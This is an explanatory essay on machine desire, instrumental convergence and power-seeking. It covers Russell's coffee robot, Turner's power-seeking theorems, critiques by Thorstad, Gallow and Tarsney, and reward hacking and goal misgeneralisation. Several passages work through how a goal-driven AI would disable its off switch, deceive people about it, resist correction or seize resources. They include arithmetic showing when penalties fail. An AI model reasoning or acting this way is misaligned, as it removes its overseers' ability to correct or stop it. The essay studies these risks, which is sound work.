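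Di Paolo's account explains hunger well, but it is harder to accept as a requirement for every desire. People want many things that do nothing to keep them alive, including some, such as a house for their grandchildren, that will come about only after they die. Enactivists can reply that self-maintenance takes broader forms than metabolism, and their approach does recognise a more general autonomy at larger scales. But the broader the requirement becomes, the easier it may be for software to meet. An emulated human brain is another difficult case, because it could run for years on a computer that technicians looked after, with nothing precarious about it from the inside, and still contain the state that makes a person get up and pour a drink.

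This view is only partly reassuring. It implies that today's machines want nothing, but a brain-like system that copied this feature of life would have a desire that conflicted with its owner's as soon as the weather got hot.

### What else goes into the machine?

Byrnes accepts most of the map argument. In *Two subsystems* he says that each of Hawkins's points seems reasonable in isolation, but objects that "a cortex by itself was never the plan." People want machines that do things, and something has to choose what such a machine does. So the finished machine will have a Steering Subsystem as well as a cortex, and its safety will depend on that subsystem, which Hawkins says little about.

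Hawkins concedes much of this in the interview. He says an intelligent system also needs a body, physical or virtual, along with goals and built-in safeguards. As an example of a safeguard, he describes his car, which obeys him until he is about to hit something and then brakes. Both men therefore expect a useful machine to have goals, but they disagree about how easily those goals can be controlled. Hawkins calls the choice of goals an interesting problem and expects the machine to keep to what its builders chose. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would reliably keep an advanced machine under control. The map argument cannot resolve this disagreement because it concerns only the part of the machine that both agree is harmless.

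Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*. One chapter says the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values. A later chapter identifies "we" with that model and says it imagines a better future while trapped in a body controlled by an ignorant old brain. A model without values could not prefer one future to another. Hawkins could easily resolve the contradiction by keeping the earlier claim and dropping the later one, but he would then have to admit that even his hopes for humanity came from the old brain.

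Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers might put into a Steering Subsystem into three groups. The first contains the drives a machine needs to become intelligent at all. His main candidate is curiosity, though he is unsure about it. He thinks a machine needs it early, when it knows nothing. A machine that had already learned a lot and was trying to invent a better solar cell would know from experience that new information helps, so its programmers could probably switch the innate drive off. Curiosity alone might also lead a machine to spend its time finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds while ignoring people and technology. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects machines to need something similar. He thinks a program that recognised speech in a sound recording might be enough for the speech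 part.

The second group contains every other innate human drive, including hunger, pain, disgust, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty. Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires any of the social ones. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and they could understand science, carry out elaborate plans, and answer questions about what is honourable without being moved by the answers. He also cites SM, a woman with no amygdala (a structure involved in fear), who more or less lacks negative social emotions. Personal acquaintance is weak evidence, but the general point is sound, since people's social drives vary a great deal without their intelligence disappearing. But none of these people lacks drives altogether. Byrnes remarks that the sociopaths were still more interested in manipulating people than toys.

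The third group contains drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects these to be common because they are the obvious ones to write. A programmer who wants an AI to make money will reward it for making money. This may work at first, but the AI may not go on wanting what the programmer had in mind. Some invented drives might be excellent for safety, such as a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but no one knows how to write that one.

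Byrnes therefore predicts that the first powerful brain-like machines will combine the drives needed for intelligence with others that researchers invent, and will lack human social instincts because nobody has worked out how the brain produces them. This prediction depends partly on what researchers do, and would be wrong if they worked out the social instincts first or refused to build the machines until they had.

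### The robot nursemaid

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman approached machine motives through the problem that an intelligent creature usually has more to do than it can manage. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argue that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. A new motive, or the fulfilment or violation of an old one, can disturb whatever the mind was already doing. Sloman (1990) summarises the argument in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group. A mind with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it cannot fully predict, needs machinery to cope with these conditions. That machinery can also produce emotional states, although nobody designed it to do so.

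Sloman separates having an emotion from feeling it, and he thinks feeling it takes extra machinery for self-monitoring. He disagrees sharply with the kind of view Di Paolo defends. He thinks a machine would need a body, or a simulated one, to have something like nausea, but that an almost bodiless intelligence could be excited about a coming mathematical discovery and disappointed when the discovery didn't work out.

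Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, show what the machinery might look like. They imagine a robot nursemaid that looks after robot babies from outside their nursery, with the help of some robot nannies that are not very intelligent. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, become ill, or turn into thugs if too many of them share a play area. The infirmary can reasonably take three babies at a time. The nannies send the nursemaid more reports than it can deal with.

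Suppose the nursemaid is planning how to get a sick baby to the infirmary when a nanny reports another baby close to a ditch. The report triggers a motive generator, which creates the goal of saving that baby. Thinking about every new goal would leave no time for action, so the system first gives the goal a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, called its insistence. A filter blocks goals that score too low, and it can become stricter when the nursemaid is busy with something vital. The new goal passes the filter, and she compares the two goals more carefully. She considers how much each matters, how soon it will be too late, what it would take, and whether there is an opportunity to do it unusually easily, such as a nanny already standing beside the ditch.

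Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that a mind can always reduce such comparisons to one number. A person may know which of two plans is better for their health and which is better for their friendships, yet have no common scale on which to add the two. This differs from the usual form of reinforcement learning, which converts every outcome into an amount of reward.

The nursemaid is a counterexample to the claim that a machine needs a body at risk before it can have motives in the action sense, because nothing in the nursery threatens her. Di Paolo could answer that the concern for the babies belongs to her designers, but she would still help a baby on the edge of a ditch.

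It is less successful as an argument against Hawkins, because Sloman begins with a mind that already has many motives and works out what else that mind needs. A map has no motives, so it needs no machinery for ranking them. Beaudoin and Sloman note that a system with a single overall goal would still need some of the same machinery, because its sub-goals can conflict. The nursemaid could be such a system, since everything she does serves the babies' well-being. But she was only a design, and Beaudoin was still turning it into a working program when the paper appeared.

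The design does show one way a conflict with human needs could arise. If a person's request is one goal among many, it may score too low to pass the filter, or it may pass but rank below another goal. The person would then have to wait for help while the machine worked on goals it had ranked higher.

### Who opens the doors?

A pure world model seems possible. A system could learn from a fixed collection of records and answer questions about them without ever choosing an action to bring about an outcome. Hawkins describes something like this, an artificial cortex that waits to be told what to learn and then answers questions. People would supply the motivation by choosing the records, asking the questions and deciding what to do with the answers. This doesn't settle whether a system designed only to predict would stay harmless in use. A close copy of the human cortex would also be a pure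 world model only if evolution left no preferences in the cortex itself, which researchers still dispute.

But Hawkins's own theory of learning makes it harder to keep the model free of desires. He holds that the brain learns mainly through movement. A person gets to know a new house by walking from room to room, opening doors and looking around, and software could explore the internet in the same way by following links. A map records what a surveyor has already explored, but a machine that makes its own map has to do the exploring itself, so it needs some way of deciding what to explore next.

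The machine's builders could make it choose at random which door to take, which would involve no desire. This would work in a small house. But if each room has four doors and the only interesting room lies ten doors away along a single route, a random walker has about a one in a million chance (1 in 4¹⁰) of going straight there. Byrnes points to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which reinforcement learners eventually beat with the help of curiosity rewards.

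One simple form of curiosity rewards a learner for improving its predictions:

r = e₁ − e₂

Here e₁ is the learner's average prediction error about a room before a visit, and e₂ is the error afterwards. If a visit to the workshop would cut the error from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. A broom cupboard the learner already knows fairly well might cut it from 0.2 to 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A television showing random static would leave the error at 0.9, for a reward of 0. Once the learner has learned these differences, it will head for the workshop, and if it can plan, it may look for a window when the door is locked. By the action account, it now wants to get into the workshop, which may conflict with what the person who locked the door wants.

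Philosophers and AI researchers sometimes make the stronger claim that a machine needs motivation to learn at all. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that a machine that learns its values must start with some motivation, because a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. This is right about a learner that has to find its own evidence but too strong for one that is given its evidence, since a network can adjust its connections to fit a stack of recordings whether or not it has a motive for doing so. Hawkins himself allows that people can learn some things just by reading a book.

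So a designer can avoid building in even curiosity if other people do the exploring. The more the machine explores for itself, the more it needs a preference about where to go. Curiosity is very different from wanting to live or to rule, and a programmer who wrote the reward for it would at least know it was there. But it is a desire, and it would be active while the machine was forming its picture of the world.

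### Would it matter that the machine didn't "really" want anything?

The lock has to keep the learner out of the workshop whether or not the learner feels any longing to get in. Some people would say it doesn't really want to get in, and if they mean that it feels no longing, they may well be right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical that AI systems have an instinct for self-preservation, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

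They might instead mean that the machine has no state that functions like a desire. According to *Superintelligence 9*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom thinks people could create a superintelligent machine with no states that function like beliefs or desires. Such a machine might still be dangerous. Hawkins's virus has no desires by any definition, and it frightens him more than an intelligent machine does. But a virus, like a habit, does not plan a way around obstacles.

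Somebody could test the difference between a system that really has desires and one that only appears to. Di Paolo's robot would hold back from work to protect itself, but a system merely carrying out instructions would have no such reason to. A system with a lasting goal would return to its plan after the conversation moved on, while one acting out a character might drop it.

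## Would a machine with an ordinary goal come to want survival and power?

LeCun and Zador point out that a robot that fetches coffee has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. Their critics reply that it may not need one, because a robot that wants to deliver coffee has a reason to stay on if it can work out that it won't deliver any once it is switched off.

Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. It might want to calculate as many digits of π as possible or, in an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. We can't infer its goal from its intelligence, but Bostrom thinks we can still predict many of the means it would use. His instrumental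 convergence thesis lists five that would make it more likely to succeed, whatever its goal: continuing to exist, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

Bostrom argues that even a machine that cared only about π would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove possible threats. People could be threats, and their bodies contain matter the machine could use. He therefore suggests that the default result of building a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

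Most of the later debate is about power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why power covers so much of Bostrom's list. A machine has at least some power to pursue its goals until it is destroyed, and resources, information and better thinking all add to what it can achieve.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of researchers arguing in the comments after LeCun shared his Scientific American article online in 2019. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell presents a toy problem about a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had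 given the robot any hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

A milder version, in which the robot can disable its own off switch, shows how the argument works. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that it cares about nothing else, and that there is a chance p = 0.1 that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can disable the switch with certainty and without losing time, its expected value is 1. So it disables the switch, and it would do so even if p were one in a million.

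Real attempts can fail. Let q be the chance that trying to disable the switch ends with no coffee delivered, for whatever reason. Disabling is then worth 1 − q, and the robot prefers it only if

1 − q > 1 − p, or q < p.

With a clumsy arm, q might be 0.3. The robot would then leave the switch alone, because disabling it is worth 0.7 and leaving it alone is worth 0.9. If engineers fit a better arm and q falls to 0.05, disabling the switch is worth 0.95, so the robot tries to do it even though its reward function hasn't changed. Better planning could have the same effect, while a robot too simple to represent the switch would have no such motive. Unlike a tiger, which wants to eat its keeper even when there are bars in the way, the robot starts trying to disable its switch only when its chance of success is high enough.

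Even the clumsy robot would gain if the switch broke by itself, since its expected value would rise from 0.9 to 1. But it has no good reason to try to break the switch. Much of the philosophical criticism of Bostrom depends on this difference between benefiting from an outcome and having good reason to pursue it.

Zador objected that killing people is a poor way to protect a coffee delivery, because they might retaliate or build protector robots that were at least as well armed. In the example, this means q is large. If the robot's attack works 99 times in 100 but people then have a 30% chance of stopping it before it reaches the desk, it succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, so q is about 0.31. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have plenty of other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed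 the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things Russell wants to avoid.

Zador is right that a violent robot would run great risks. Those risks give a robot a stronger reason not to attack a person than not to disable the switch, because a loosened wire might go unnoticed until somebody needed the switch. So q could be small even for a robot that would lose any fight.

### What would a safeguard have to cover?

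LeCun thought the argument would matter only if people who could design superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them goals without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but engineers fit brakes. He proposed adding safeguard terms to the machine's objective, and a way to add more if it misbehaved in ways nobody had foreseen. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. This is true if its job is to fetch a single cup, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee never finishes its job.

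Suppose the designers add a safeguard by subtracting a penalty c from the robot's reward if it disables the switch. Disabling is then worth 1 − q − c. The table shows what the robot does in five cases.

| Chance of switch-off (p) | Chance the attempt fails (q) | Penalty (c) | Leave the switch | Disable it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | disable |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | leave |
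| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | leave |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | disable |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | −1 | leave |

A penalty of 0.5 works when the robot estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. It fails when somebody is walking towards the switch and p has risen to 0.9, which is when people most need the switch to work. The penalty has to exceed p − q, so anything above 1 is always enough for this robot. But if the robot later carries medicine and a delivery is worth 100, a penalty of 2 will not stop it from disabling the switch when p is 0.1, because leaving the switch alone is worth 90 and disabling it is worth 98 after the penalty.

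If the designers set the penalty at a million, a one in 100,000 chance of knocking the switch by accident would carry an expected penalty of 10, and a robot that could earn only 1 by fetching coffee would stay in its cupboard. They could avoid this by penalising only deliberate interference, but they would need a way to tell what was deliberate.

LeCun's fix also has to cover every other way the robot could keep people from switching it off. The robot could lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, or tell people that the switch is broken. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's general description of the problem. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. A penalty for disabling the switch adds one variable to the objective but leaves out whether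 the kitchen door is locked. A broader penalty, on anything that makes people less likely to switch the robot off, would also penalise making good coffee, because people are less likely to switch off a robot that does its job well.

In the 2019 exchange, another participant, Richard Mallah, raised the same difficulty. He thought there were too many caveats to add one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

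LeCun's answer to such gaps is to correct the objective when problems appear. He said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both men, since Facebook got the objective wrong and then changed it. But Facebook's software could not anticipate its engineers' corrections and plan around them.

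A robot that planned ahead might try to avoid being corrected. Suppose that technicians want it to care about spills, and that it would then walk more slowly and deliver only 80% of its orders. It now expects to deliver 90%, so the change would be worse by its present goal, and it has a reason to avoid the technicians. Bostrom includes goal preservation in his list for this reason. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that he is mistaken, because an agent that changes its goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has. This may show that a robot with a new goal has done nothing irrational, but it is less reassuring about what the robot would do before the change, while it still has the old goal.

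LeCun also claimed that instrumental sub-goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. This is partly true. If a delivery is worth R to the robot, and disabling its switch raises the chance of delivery from q to p, the robot gains at most R × (p − q) by disabling it. That gain can't exceed R, so a robot that places little value on delivering coffee has little reason to disable its switch. But as p approaches 1 and q approaches 0, the instrumental motive becomes almost as strong as the goal it serves.

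Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, moderated the discussion. He thought the disagreement was essentially about whether people can handle misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. Bengio also worried that, even if careful designers had good safeguards, somebody stupid or greedy for power might release a dangerous machine without them, a risk that no off switch removes.

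### People don't fetch coffee like that

Hinton claims that an intelligent agent will work out that it needs to survive. Asked about this by Quanta Magazine in 2026, Melanie Mitchell replied that it is a very old argument with a false assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks people who expect this of AI are picturing something more like a large corporation, an idea she takes from the writer Ted Chiang. A corporation can pursue shareholder value at all costs, but people don't pursue anything that way.

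Mitchell is right about the person with the coffee. Hardly anyone tries to stop a colleague on the way to the kitchen, so p is close to zero, and trying to take over the building would be risky, so q is high. Most importantly, the colleague has other desires, including keeping their job and not hurting people. But people do take smaller precautions that fit the theory. For example, a courier who only wants to finish her round will lock her bicycle and charge her phone.

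So her observation does not show that instrumental reasoning is a mistake. It shows that in people, other desires and a sense of what is feasible usually keep such reasoning within bounds. To apply it to a machine, we need to know whether the machine has anything similar. A brain-like machine with many drives might, whereas Russell's robot, which wants only one thing, does not. (Di Paolo's objection is different, since he thinks survival has to be a system's core goal and cannot be a sub-goal.)

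### Three rooms and an off switch

Russell's robot has a known goal, but Bostrom's claim covers machines whose goals we don't know. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something about such machines. They asked what optimal policies, the ones that earn the highest expected reward, have in common across many reward functions.

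Suppose a robot can end up in one of four situations and stay there: on in the kitchen, on in the office, on in the corridor, or off. Its reward depends only on which situation it ends up in. If we assign any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to these situations at random, "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, the robot can get the highest reward only by staying on, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 "on" situations and one "off" situation, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

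Roughly speaking, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" in their theorem by taking a reward function, considering every way of swapping its rewards between states, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They treat shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward and can reach at least two other states where it could stay, then most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of lasting patterns of states by staying alive, optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's usual score.

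Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, across a range of reward functions, to get what it wants from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would earn starting from state s, including the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts that reward, R(s), because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the toy case is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the robot can move from any room to any other in one step, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. Each room has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

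This kind of power-seeking can be harmless. Turner and colleagues note that a robot walking through a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Optimal policies also don't always seek power. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to an extra outcome, but reaching the other outcomes through it takes longer.

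Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also say they don't yet understand when power-seeking in their sense takes power away from others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and studied other decision-makers, including ones that choose at random or learn from experience. They found that many of these are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their settings can point them at different outcomes.

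Turner himself became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected to its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes a machine that maximises its reward function, but training may not produce such a machine.

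### How should anyone count possible goals?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) tests the theorem by replacing the single off state that follows shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can move around in but never leave. If the toy case has nine different dreams, nine of its twelve possible outcomes are in Dreamland, so a random ranking puts the best outcome there three times in four. By the same kind of counting, most machines would choose to be shut down.

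If this is right, designers could solve the problem by offering their machines a Dreamland. A more natural reply is that a sensible machine would see hardly any difference between the dreams and treat them as one outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but anyone who gives it is no longer relying on the number of states. The argument then depends on which differences the machine cares about, which the number of states doesn't determine.

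He also doubts that we can learn much about a particular machine by shuffling rewards. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes somebody who would rob her, but that doesn't mean the man could easily have turned out that way, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of criminal permutations without making him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think one that avoids bad power-seeking may be hard to find.

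J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines a superintelligent machine called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all the desires it could have. If Sia faces a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act is to keep calculating π and the other is to pause to repurpose humanity's atoms.

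With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. A certain outcome may suit Sia's desires very well or very badly, while a gamble over many outcomes averages the good with the bad and is less likely to be the best option. In his illustration, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing one act, 33% another and 29% the third. He also finds that, over a series of decisions, Sia is biased towards preserving its present desires and towards choices that leave it with more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Keeping a new and disruptive machine alive might even leave more to chance than ending its life.

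Gallow and Turner disagree less than it seems. If the toy robot has to choose now between "off" and "on in the kitchen", each is equally likely to be the better option under a random reward. If it can choose between "off" and staying on to pick a room later, staying on is better three times in four, which is an example of the bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later. Survival has this advantage only when it leaves more choices open. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that critics should object to how he spreads probability over Sia's desires, and asked them which distribution they would use instead.

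Nobody has a good answer for machines in general, and the count matters much less once we know how a particular machine acquired its goals. But Russell's example does not depend on random goals. His robot has exactly the goal its designer gave it, and it can deliver coffee only if it stays on.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom claims that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad distinguishes these two claims from a much stronger third, that many agents would pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the case for existential catastrophe needs the third claim and that the leading arguments do not establish it.

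Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire would help him but isn't worth the time or the risk of failure. He also describes a machine that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or collect resources would only delay the delivery.

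A robot that is almost certain to achieve its goal has little to gain from more power. Suppose the coffee robot has disabled its switch and only a 0.001 chance of failure remains. Seizing the whole building might remove that too, but by the same rule as before, the seizure would be worth trying only if its chance of going wrong were below one in a thousand. With an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, the machine can always gain from more power, because more computers mean more digits. Such a goal also has no single moment of success whose probability the machine could raise. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

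Thorstad's bank example depends on his scruples, so it is less reassuring about machines than about people. Byrnes expects the first powerful brain-like machines to lack human social instincts, which may be the source of much of the human concern for fairness and other people. A machine without them might still leave the bank alone for fear of the police, but that fear would restrain it less as its chances of escape improved.

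Thorstad thinks that advanced systems may pick up moral limits by other means. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said that its goal would be to end suffering without creating unnecessary harm. The reply shows that a system can understand the unstated limits of an instruction. But it is weak evidence about what would motivate a system that could carry out the plan, since such a system might understand those limits without caring about them, like the sociopaths Byrnes knew who could explain what was honourable.

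### Almost absolute power

Tarsney knows these criticisms but thinks the claim about power still contains some truth. He assumes that agents maximise the expected satisfaction of their goals, and he describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it.

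Survival usually passes this test. A machine that survives can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being destroyed, or it can do something else. This argument is slightly idealised, as Tarsney admits, and so is his similar argument about information. Information gained without giving anything up never reduces a machine's options, because the machine can always ignore what it learns. But real choices nearly always add some options and remove others.

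When two positions give a machine different abilities, there may be no way to rank them by power that predicts which one it will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the machine must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others a one in three chance each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others a one in six chance each. If the machine is easily pleased, and values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, the first ability is worth 1 to it and the second only 5/6. If it is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the first ability is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. So we can't say which ability a machine will want without knowing something about how demanding its goals are.

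The uncertainty shrinks as a machine gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value could do no better than absolute power and would strictly prefer it to most other positions. If its present position were bad, the agent might take large risks to gain absolute power. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects his results to predict much less about machines in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control and seeking power is risky. A machine in such a world could reasonably decline to seek power if that meant giving up a safe position for a small chance of control.

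Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else could stop them. Similarly, the coffee robot can be sure of delivering the coffee only if the person at its switch can't turn it off.

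Tarsney does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and he says it is unclear how hard alignment will be. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The coffee robot example supports his view that the danger is greatest when a machine has nearly absolute power. Almost nothing could then go wrong when the robot disabled its switch, so q would be close to zero and even a slight risk of being switched off would be a reason to disable it. A weak robot with the same goal might leave its switch alone for years, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do after an upgrade.

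## Would a learning machine want what its designers rewarded?

Russell's coffee robot has exactly the goal its designer wrote down. The designers of a brain-like learner would instead write a reward function, and the machine would form its desires as it learned. The designers could reward the wrong thing, and even if they rewarded the right thing, the machine might come to want something else.

### How a reward becomes a plan

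*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn to do most of what people can do. It has three parts that learn: a world-model that predicts what will happen, a value function that estimates how good that would be, and a planner that looks for courses of action with high estimates. The reward function is separate code that programmers write.

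Byrnes concludes that the reward function and the value function are bound to differ, though by how much is an open question. The reward function receives only the inputs that programmers connect to it, such as a camera, a button or a bank balance, while the value function evaluates concepts in the world-model. People can't like football before they have a concept of it, or plan to bring about a pattern they have never thought of, even if they would find it rewarding. But they can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no innate reward circuit could evaluate.

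A very simplified model shows how value gets attached to concepts. Let xᵢ be 1 if a thought contains concept i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the value that the learner has attached to that concept so far. The value of the whole thought is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

When a reward r arrives, the learner adjusts every concept that was in the thought:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(r − V)xᵢ

This is the rule from the bakery example, but it now assigns credit to concepts instead of places. The planner then proposes plans and keeps those whose concepts have a high total value.

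Value also has to spread from ends to means, as it did to the bus ticket. Byrnes suspects that the human brain has no built-in label to tell valued means from valued ends, so a means can become an end, as the postal clerk's job did. Suppose a programmer who cares about climate change tries to make a machine want whatever she wants. The machine may come to want climate change solved as an end in itself, and keep working on it even if she tells it to stop.

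### A machine that runs a shop

Rewarding a machine for raising a bank balance, which Byrnes expects somebody to try, can go wrong in both ways. Suppose a company that sells garden chairs online lets a brain-like machine run the shop. The machine gains one point for every £1,000 the company's balance rises and loses one for every £1,000 it falls. The owners want an honest and profitable business.

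The machine could borrow £50,000 and repay £55,000 after 100 days. If γ is 0.99 per day, the loan adds 50 points now, and the repayment subtracts 55 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 20. The deal is therefore worth about 30 points to the machine, even though it loses the company £5,000. Raising γ to 0.9999 would make the loan unattractive, but it would not discourage the machine from billing people who had ordered nothing. The machine might also alter the record from which the reward function reads the balance. AI researchers call this wireheading, meaning that a system takes control of its own reward signal.

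In all these cases the reward function measures the wrong thing, a mistake called reward misspecification. When a system exploits the mistake, researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes connects the mistake with Goodhart's law, the principle that pursuing a measure of what you want is very different from pursuing what you want. According to one story, a Soviet factory with a limited supply of leather earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. Thorstad gives two examples from machine learning. One program was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick when the program let go, so it stood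 the brick on end and dropped it.

The shop's machine could go wrong in another way. Suppose every order during training brought in a profit of £1,000, so the concepts "an order" and "the balance rises" were always in the machine's thoughts together when the reward of 1 arrived. If α is 0.25, the value of each concept goes from 0 to 0.25 after the first sale and to 0.375 after the second, and levels off at 0.5. Together the concepts then predict the reward perfectly, so learning stops, with half the value attached to orders.

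The machine then considers selling chairs at cost. It expects ten orders and no change in the balance, so it values the plan at 10 × 0.5, or 5. Selling at the normal price would bring four profitable orders, which it values at 4. It chooses to sell at cost, although the reward function would give it nothing for doing so. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner picks up a goal that fits all its past rewards but no longer matches the reward function in a new situation. Byrnes's own example is a machine that loses points for lying. Its past rewards fit "avoid lying" and "avoid getting caught lying" equally well.

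People make similar mistakes about what caused a feeling or a reward, and some superstitions probably begin this way. Byrnes mentions the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, believed she had found true love, and later learned she was coming down with flu.

### Keys and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this second failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of their games, an agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest it opened earned a reward and used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It now needed only half the keys, but it kept going out of its way to collect more than it could use.

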